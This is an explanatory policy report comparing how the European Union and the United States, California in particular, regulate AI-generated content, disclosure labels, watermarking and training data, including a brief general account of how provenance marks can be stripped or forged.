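# How the United States and the European Union Regulate AI-Generated Content and Training Data

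## Who makes the rules on each side, and what they cover

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Companies build it by training it on huge collections of existing material, much of it copied from the public web. The European Union and the United States both have rules on the content these systems produce and the material used to train them, but very different institutions write those rules. In the EU, most of them are statutes that cover all 27 member states. In the US, they come from Congress, fifty state legislatures, federal agencies and the courts, which often disagree, so some questions have no single American rule.

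People use the phrase "AI content rules" for three things that are better kept apart:

- Prohibitions on output. Nobody may make or offer a certain kind of material, whatever notice comes with it.
- Duties of disclosure. The material is lawful, but somebody has to tell the audience that a machine made or altered it.
- Limits on training data. These concern which books, photographs or personal details a developer may copy in order to build a model, and they apply even if the model never produces anything objectionable.

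All three can apply to one product, such as an image generator. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned companies from putting an image generator on the market if its purpose is to undress identifiable people without their consent. EU law also requires the generator's maker to put a machine-readable signal in the harmless pictures it produces, and restricts which photographs the maker can copy to train it.

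Under EU law, a *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper that illustrates an article with it. Each bears part of the EU's duty to mark and label AI content.

### How the European Union legislates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt them. Most of these laws are regulations or directives. According to the Commission's *Types of EU law*, a regulation binds everyone in every member state as soon as it enters into force, without national legislation. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write its own law to reach it, generally within two years, so the rules can differ among the 27 member states. If a state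 fails to write that law, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against it.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations starting in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, has since changed some of the dates. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council agreed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Act's demanding rules for "high-risk" systems would have started to apply. The Omnibus postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the disclosure rules in place, apart from a four-month grace period on marking for products already on the market.

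Codes of practice rank below the statutes and are voluntary. Companies can follow them to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signing one helps a company make its case to a regulator. But the Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", and signatories are not legally presumed to comply.

### The four European laws

**The AI Act** (2024) regulates AI as a product and sorts AI systems by risk. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), published by the European Parliament's research service, describes four categories: a short list of banned practices, high-risk systems with heavy obligations, systems that raise "transparency risks", and systems with minimal risk. The Act regulates chatbots and image generators mostly through its transparency rules. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the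 large language models behind chatbots. These providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The maximum EU fine depends on the type of rule broken. For breaches of the transparency rules, it is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). For banned practices, it is €35 million or 7%, and in both cases the higher figure applies, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

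**The Digital Services Act** (2022), also a regulation, covers companies that carry other people's content, such as web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must act once it does know, and it must give users a way to report such material. Other EU laws and national laws define what is illegal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society, take measures against them, and pay for independent audits. According to Goodwin, the AI Act's new ban is aimed at the tools that create sexual deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act at their distribution.

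**The General Data Protection Regulation**, or GDPR (2016), governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to collect or use this data. People can also ask to see their data, object to some uses and, in certain cases, demand deletion. The regulation affects AI training because any large copy of the web contains many names, faces and opinions, and making a post public does not exempt it from the GDPR.

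**The Copyright Directive** (2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Research organisations and cultural institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and rightholders cannot refuse. Anyone else may copy lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. This reservation, known as the *opt-out*, must be machine-readable for works online. Legislators agreed on these exceptions three years before ChatGPT appeared, and rightholders and developers dispute how far they cover generative models. Because the law is a directive, national courts apply their own country's version, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the common text when a national court asks it to.

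### Who enforces them

Marcelin calls the AI Act's enforcement a hybrid. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, the finished products, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models. The Omnibus then gave the AI Office authority over many systems as well. Under the amended Article 75, the Office alone supervises a system whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. It also has sole authority over AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine.

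Suppose a newspaper in Lyon uses OpenAI's own image tool to make a deepfake, an AI-made picture that could pass for a real event, and publishes it without a label. French authorities deal with the newspaper, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. The AI Office deals with OpenAI. If the newspaper had used an app that a small company built on another company's model, national authorities would deal with the app and the AI Office with the underlying model.

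When the AI Office supervises a company's AI system, the Omnibus lets the Office enter business premises, copy records, order the company to open the system to its officials, and impose fines. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fines. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must answer within four months.

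Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 states, Marcelin reports. Some states may therefore have nobody to enforce duties that apply across the EU. When the AI Office began enforcing the Act in August 2026, the Commission said that results would depend on governments naming these authorities and giving them enough resources.

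The other three laws have their own enforcers. National data protection authorities apply the GDPR. In cross-border cases one of them takes the lead, usually the authority in the country where the company has its main European office. The Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and national regulators supervise most of the others. Copyright holders largely enforce their rights through private lawsuits.

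### The American side: Congress and the states

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. By May 2025, fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced in Congress since 2017 had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were enacted as parts of spending or defence bills. Congress has passed only narrow legislation on AI content, chiefly a 2025 law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Federal agencies otherwise rely on existing powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority over deceptive business practices.

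Congress did not appear close to passing a broader law in the autumn of 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that legislators had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. By November, Senate Democrats were debating how to pass rules quickly in the next Congress, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

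In the United States, the states act first. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, after 159 in all of 2025. Those totals include laws on other subjects, such as health insurers' use of AI and automated pricing, but a fair number concern what AI produces. Fourteen of the 2026 laws deal with companion chatbots and similar products, and most of these require a warning that the chatbot is not human. Legislatures under both parties have also taken up intimate images made without consent. Companies often have more difficulty with the variety of laws than with any single one. Engine, a group that lobbies on behalf of startups, points out in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

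### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, which can ban any content from their own services. It is the main obstacle for legislators who want to regulate AI output, and it applies differently to bans than to labeling requirements.

A law that forbids speech because of what it says must normally survive *strict scrutiny*. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. Few laws pass this test. A handful of categories are exempt, including fraud, defamation, obscenity, true threats and sexual images of real children. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority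 of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lack protection simply because they are false. A state that wants to ban a deceptive AI video must therefore identify a specific harm beyond the deception and leave room for satire.

In principle, US courts are as suspicious of laws that compel speech as of laws that restrict it. But since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they have been more lenient toward laws that require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, provided the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A required notice that a chatbot is a machine fits this standard fairly well. The standard is a poor fit for mandatory labels on political parody, which is not advertising and may stop being funny once labeled.

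European legislators must respect free expression too, under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's proportionality test weighs a restriction against its aim, which leaves them more room to regulate than US legislators have.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, because courts may not treat a service as the publisher of somebody else's words. Unlike a host under the European rule, a platform generally keeps this protection even if it learns of a defamatory post and leaves it up. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and Congress has also excluded some sex trafficking cases.

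Section 230 protects a company only for information that another party provided, not for material the company helped to create or develop. Chatbots are a hard case because the user writes the prompt but the company's model composes the answer. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that such output would fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point. His reading seems more natural, though a developer could argue that its model only rearranges what others have written.

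### Fair use

American copyright law has no exception written for data mining. Developers rely on *fair use*, a general defence that permits some copying without a licence. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", that is, whether it adds something with a new purpose;
2. the nature of the copied work, with more protection for fiction than for factual writing;
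3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

No single factor is decisive, and the Act has no formula for combining them. The copier has to prove the defence, usually after the copying has happened. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so two courts can disagree about very similar training runs until an appeals court or the Supreme Court settles the question. A European developer can at least check for an opt-out before copying.

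### Preemption

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find implied preemption where nobody could obey both laws at once, where the state law obstructs the federal one, or where federal rules cover the whole field. A federal statute may set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

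Federal law already preempts some state laws in this area. The Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, so the fight over copying for AI training takes place mainly in federal court rather than in state capitals. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. A president's order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, because preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. This limits Washington's campaign against state rules. Preemption does not apply to European rules, which the federal government can oppose only through diplomacy and trade pressure.

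| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What output is illegal? | AI Act for certain tools; other EU law and national law for the content | State legislatures, and Congress on narrow subjects, within First Amendment limits |
| What must companies disclose about output? | AI Act; national authorities and the AI Office enforce it | Mostly state legislatures, within First Amendment limits |
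| What works may developers copy for training? | Copyright Directive, through national laws and courts | Federal courts, case by case, under fair use |
| What personal data may they use? | GDPR; national data protection authorities enforce it | Mostly state privacy laws |
| What must platforms do about users' posts? | Digital Services Act; the Commission supervises the largest | Little, under Section 230, unless Congress makes an exception |

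## Europe's duty to mark and label AI content

Article 50 of the AI Act is the EU's general rule on telling people that a machine produced what they are reading, watching or hearing. It gives providers two duties and deployers two more, but bans nothing. A fifth paragraph sets out how and when to give the information. A *mark* is a signal, added by the provider of the AI system, that software can read and people usually cannot notice. The deployer who publishes the content adds a *label*, which is a notice that people can see or hear.

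| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output and make it detectable | Standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
| 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | |
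| 50(4) | Deployer who publishes deepfakes or text on matters of public interest | Label them | Lighter rule for art and satire; text that a human has reviewed |

All four paragraphs also have an exception for law enforcement. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, the AI Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 December, but only for marking. An older chatbot that also generates images therefore had to identify itself as AI from August but had until December to start marking its images. Nobody has to retroactively label deepfakes from before August, but a website that published a text in September must label it even if AI wrote it in July.

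Because the article is short, much of its interpretation depends on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which contain fifty pages of definitions and examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. According to the cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for translations.

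### Who has to comply

A provider in California or Shenzhen has to comply with Article 50 if people in the EU use what its system produces. The article also covers open-source systems, although the Act exempts many open-source releases from its other rules. The duties apply to finished systems, so a company that publishes only a model has none under Article 50. The European Commission still encourages it to build marking into the model, so that companies using the model can rely on it.

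The organisation, not the employee who uses the AI system, is responsible for the deployer's duties. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer, but the brand that commissioned the advertisement is not one if it let the agency choose the method.

The labelling duty does not cover private individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The Commission's examples of exempt use include a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way loses the exemption. The duty also does not cover platforms that only carry other people's content, because they are not deployers. A private individual's fake video of a politician can therefore circulate across Europe without a visible label and without breaching Article 50, as long as the generator marked the file. Viewers will learn that it is fake only if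 a platform reads the mark and chooses to tell them. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of such fakes as one of the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks.

### Telling people that they face a machine

The first duty covers systems built for a two-way exchange with a person. This includes customer service chatbots but not spam filters or tools that suggest replies to staff who then write to the customer. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose that they are artificial and name the person they act for. If the provider cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a human, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the Act does not mention agents, so the requirements for them rest on the guidelines.

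One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell users that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission expects reminders when users are children, seek health or financial advice, or might grow attached to an AI companion. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the product an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs".

Providers can skip the notice where it is obvious that a person is interacting with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or the characters in a single-player video game. A lifelike robot pet needs a notice. The exception probably covers almost no consumer products, since most of them also reach children and elderly people.

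The third paragraph covers systems that infer emotions or sort people by their faces or bodies, so it concerns surveillance more than content. A museum that uses cameras to guess visitors' ages, for example, can inform them with a sign at the entrance.

### What providers must mark

Article 50(2) requires providers both to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way and to give people the means of detecting the mark. Their solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. *Interoperable* means that detection works across different companies' systems, *robust* that it still works after common alterations or a deliberate attack, and *reliable* that it is accurate under normal conditions. Providers may take cost into account and do not have to invent new techniques.

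The European Commission excludes source code, very short text such as captions, and messages that pass only between machines from the duty. A film studio has to mark only the final output of its production, not the intermediate steps. A narrow exclusion also covers strictly technical material that stays within a company. Ropes & Gray warn that ordinary prose accompanying software, such as a README file, is not exempt just because the code is.

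The exceptions for editing are harder to apply, because nearly every photo app and word processor now contains some AI. The test is whether the tool changes the meaning, style or intent of what the user put in. The Commission's examples look like this:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Rewriting text so that its style and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising it |
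| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Removing a person, if that changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Changing someone's skin colour |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |

Some of these distinctions are debatable. A poor translation can distort an article more than a careful summary does, and a colourised historical photograph contains colours that the software estimated. An app that offers both kinds of editing has to mark only some of its output.

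### What deployers must label

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can count. This interpretation fits the Act's aim, since an invented eyewitness can mislead people as well as a copy of a real one. But it stretches the meaning of the word, and a company facing a fine over an invented face might well ask a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

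Whether content is a deepfake depends on how it would appear to the audience the deployer can foresee, including any children or elderly people, regardless of any intent to deceive. Deepfakes include a cloned voice of a podcast presenter, a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff, and an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, and neither does a real car in front of a generated landscape unless the picture misleads people about the car.

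A lighter disclosure rule applies to a deepfake only if it belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's examples are a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor and a humorous image that criticises a politician's decisions. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

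The duty covers text only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This includes an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media account and a listed company's AI-written report to investors. It does not include a fantasy novel, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, since that summary is not published.

Under a broad exception for edited text, no label is necessary if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to know the subject and at least check the facts. A spell-check is not enough, and any substantive change by AI after the editor's approval cancels the exception. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers if an editor has reviewed it properly, so readers cannot assume that a human wrote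 an unlabelled text. The exception does not cover pictures, so the newspaper in Lyon from the earlier example would have to label its deepfake however carefully its editors had checked it.

### The code of practice

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts wrote the code of practice that turns these duties into technical steps, after three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 and found it adequate on 8 July, and a board of member state representatives agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

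Regulators will mainly check whether companies that signed the code have done what it requires. Companies that don't sign have to prove that their own methods are adequate, and they can expect more requests for information. The European Commission suggests that they compare their methods with the code point by point. If a signatory breaks the rules, regulators may reduce its fine to take account of the commitments it did carry out.

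The guidelines allow a provider to use just one marking technique if it passes all the legal tests. According to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the code's drafters concluded that no technique currently does. Signatories therefore put both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, at minimum, on images, audio and video. They also forbid their users to strip the metadata. Free-standing text, the kind people copy and paste, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Passages under 200 tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process), or about 150 words, need no watermark. An earlier draft let companies offer a provenance certificate instead of watermarking text, but the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that the final version dropped this option.

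Providers must also offer a detection tool. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), the tool is free in principle, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if running it is expensive. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers never pay. Providers must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is over, according to PPC Land. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector in turn.

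The code includes an EU icon for deployers in three versions: one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that opens a second layer of information. Deployers may use an equivalent label instead. Either must be noticeable without a click. On video, it appears at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. On text, it goes near the headline or in the colophon, the box that names the publisher, where few readers are likely to look. Audio needs a spoken notice. Publishers who rely on the editorial exception must document how they review texts.

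### How signed metadata works, and how it gets lost

The code does not name a technology for the signed metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the description. C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. The image generator computes a *hash* of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
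2. It writes a small record that contains the hash, the name of the tool, the time, and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company, much as a certificate links a website to its owner.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file.

Anyone with a C2PA reader can then compute the hash again and check the signature. If somebody has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of its edits.

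A C2PA record is easy to remove because it is stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. A screenshot creates a new file with the same visible picture and no record. Many websites and messaging apps discard the metadata when they compress images, and free tools delete it in seconds. A missing record doesn't look suspicious, because most genuine photographs have no C2PA record either.

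A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but it does not show that the record is true. A dishonest developer could sign a statement that a synthetic picture came from a camera, and the only remedy would be to stop trusting that developer's certificate.

### How watermarks work, and how they fail

The code pairs metadata with a watermark because a watermark is part of the content itself. A common way to watermark images is to train two neural networks together, one to change the pixels very slightly and the other to detect the change. During training, engineers compress, crop and blur the changed images before passing them to the second network, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives these edits. Such a watermark will usually survive a screenshot.

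*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes watermarks added to a finished image from those that form while the model generates it. The first kind is more vulnerable to geometric changes such as rotation. Neither kind is safe from a determined attacker. One attack adds noise to the image and has a second AI model redraw it, which can remove the watermark while leaving the scene almost the same. Another copies a watermark onto a genuine photograph so that a detector reports it as AI-made. A politician might use this second attack to discredit a real photograph that incriminates them.

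Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes by choosing each token from several plausible ones. In a simple watermarking scheme, the model uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. Google's SynthID uses a more elaborate version of this idea for text.

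In a text of *T* tokens by someone who knows nothing of the key, about half will be green by chance. If the detector counts *G* green tokens, it can measure how unusual the result is:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65%. A 200-token text would then have 130 green tokens and a z of about 4.2, which human text would reach by chance less than once in 10,000 cases. A 60-token text with the same share would have 39 green tokens and a z of 2.3, which human text would reach by chance more than once in a hundred cases. A teacher who checked a thousand short answers at that threshold would accuse more than ten innocent students. A minimum length like the code's 200 tokens therefore makes sense.

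Paraphrasing weakens the watermark similarly. If rewording the 200-token text lowers its green share to 57.5%, z falls to 2.1, a score that about one in fifty human texts would also reach. Translation usually destroys the signal. The scheme also works only where the model can choose among several suitable tokens. A list of the EU's member states can carry almost no watermark, because only one token is right at most steps.

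Two further problems affect both images and text. People who download an open model run it on their own computers and can often switch the watermark off. The free public detectors that the code requires also help forgers, who can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds a mark. Companies can limit how many checks each person makes, but public detectors would still give forgers some help.

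The code leaves *forensic* detection optional. Forensic tools look for traces of AI in content that was never marked or has lost its mark. According to Paul, Weiss, the available tools do not yet meet the Act's quality requirements.

### Who signed, and who did not

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and roughly half of them were small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The deployers included Lufthansa, Getty Images and Bulgari. In September the public list had 95 signatures for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and many organisations had signed both. xAI, Midjourney, Apple and Amazon were not on the list, but they have the same legal duties as other companies for any products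 that fall under Article 50.

Google and Meta signed the code but raised concerns about it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that adding rules while the technology is still changing could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. She also warned that people will struggle to find useful context if "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" flood the web. Meta made much the same point four days later, saying it wanted to avoid "overwhelming people" with labels, as PPC Land reports. In 2025, Meta had refused to sign a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models.

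Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the worry about too many labels is reasonable, and the Commission's guidelines also mention "banner blindness". It is a poor argument against marking, though, because people don't see the marks. Google is also spreading its own watermark, SynthID, and Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in its use. If enough companies share one watermark, that would solve much of the problem of incompatible detectors, but it would also give Google considerable power over how the world checks images.

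### Does it work?

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) provides the best baseline for marking. It examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) had adequate deepfake labelling. The labelling figure is less worrying because Article 50 makes deployers responsible for the visible label. But most of the generators lacked the marking that the law now requires, and a code signed by the largest companies does little about the many small apps built on other people's models. The study appeared more than a year before the duty began, so it measured voluntary marking. Repeating it after 2 December 2026 would show how many generators comply.

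To inform viewers, marks also have to reach them. The Washington Post (2025) tested this in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, using a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried C2PA metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, and it put the notice in a description that users had to click to open. The test used only one video and took place before Article 50 applied, and platforms may have improved since. But Article 50 does not require platforms to read the marks in users' posts.

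Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and be less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline "false". An AI label therefore makes accurate text somewhat less credible without helping readers identify inaccurate text.

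Labelling content as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly all participants believed them. The experiment used text, so it provides little evidence about deepfake videos, where knowing that an event never happened ought to matter more.

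Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid the label. PPC Land cites a 2025 study by the advertising company Raptive in which reader trust fell by half when AI content was involved. A website that believes this figure will want to use the editorial exception, which is good only if it leads to real fact-checking rather than just paperwork.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Days before the duties began, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. Marking is easier to check than labelling. An inspector can test marking by generating a hundred pictures and running them through the provider's detector. To prove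 that a publisher failed to label a deepfake, the inspector first has to show that AI made or altered the picture, and the easiest proof is a surviving mark.

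## California's provenance law and its election deepfake bans

California has regulated AI-generated pictures, video and sound in two ways. Its AI Transparency Act requires the companies behind AI generators to mark everything the generators produce, regardless of what it shows. Two laws from 2024 tried to stop deceptive fakes of politicians from circulating before elections. The Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as most of Article 50, and the legislature has already amended it. A federal judge struck down both election laws in August 2025.

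### What the Transparency Act requires

The legislature passed the act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942). In 2025 it added to the act with Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), which also postponed the start by seven months. The version that took effect in August, printed in the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), covered any publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The company that produced the system had three main duties:

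1. It had to put a hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", in every image, video and audio file the system created. The mark gave the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.
2. It had to offer users a visible label, or "manifest disclosure", which they could add if they wished.
3. It had to provide a free detection tool. Anyone could upload a file or paste a link and find out whether that company's system had made or altered the content.

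The visible label is unlikely to stop deception, because users who want to fool people won't choose to add it. The act also doesn't cover text, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). This omission probably matters less than it seems, because text watermarks are fragile.

AB 853 extended the act to companies that don't make AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes the overall plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and showing people both labels online.

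From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for provenance metadata that follows a widely adopted standard. If the metadata reliably shows that AI made the content or that a camera recorded it, they must tell users and let them inspect the details. They also may not knowingly strip the metadata, to the extent technically feasible. Article 50 has no such rule. From 2027, the seven apps that showed the Washington Post's marked test video without any notice could face penalties in California for doing so again.

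From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the hidden mark. This rule addresses open models, but its effect will be limited because users can still switch off the marking after the download, and a website that never tests its models may not know which ones comply.

Starting in 2028, manufacturers must make new cameras, phones and voice recorders attach a record of the manufacturer, model and time by default. A forger could still photograph an AI picture on a good screen, and the resulting file would carry a valid camera record.

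### SB 1000 changes the rules after eight weeks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million users, so the act now covers any generative AI system that the public in California can use. It also ended the exemption for film, television and streaming services, leaving only the one for video games without user-made content.

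SB 1000 also abolished the optional visible label, which companies had to offer by 2 August and could remove two months later. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels suggest a simple choice between real and fake. In his statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he warned that viewers may take unlabelled content for authentic and distrust labelled content, whether or not they have reason to. Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines supports his point about distrust. The European Union still requires visible labels on deepfakes, although it has the same evidence.

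Becker also wanted to close a gap between the two earlier bills. Platforms only have to read marks that follow widely adopted standards, but he thought the 2024 text did not ensure that generators would use those standards. A company could have complied with a mark that no platform would read. Hidden marks must now follow widely adopted standards or be compatible with them.

The free tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", and companies may send users to a qualifying tool made by someone else. The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for a mark and cannot show whether an unmarked picture came from AI.

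California's SB 1000 exempts "minor modifications" from marking, including technical operations such as cropping, resizing and changes to colour. The European Commission instead asks whether an edit changes the meaning, style or intent of the original. Taken literally, the Californian exemption would let an app darken a person's skin without marking the picture, while the Commission specifically names that edit as one that needs a mark. Conversely, an app that removes a passer-by from a holiday photograph probably has to mark the picture in California, but in Europe only if the removal changes what the picture means. California's test is easier for programmers to apply, but Europe's more closely reflects the purpose of the rule.

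The bill also changed what a company must do when a business that licenses its generator disables the marking. Once the company knows, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the business. A notified business has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If the business doesn't comply, the company must report it to the state's attorney general. The company has no duty to check on its licensees, so the procedure depends on someone else noticing that the marking has been disabled.

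The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, and the committee recorded no opposition. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, said it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. On the same day, the Governor of California announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks and a right to access metadata in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This appears to be AB 2713, a bill on platforms and provenance data that Morgan Lewis listed as pending in August.

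### One picture under both laws

Suppose a San Francisco company runs an image generator with five million monthly users in California and Germany. A political consultant uses it to make a realistic picture of a mayor taking an envelope of cash from a property developer.

The company has to mark the picture in both the EU and California. California also specifies what the mark must convey, including the system's version and when the picture was made. A signed C2PA record can hold all of this, so the marks the EU code calls for can probably satisfy both laws.

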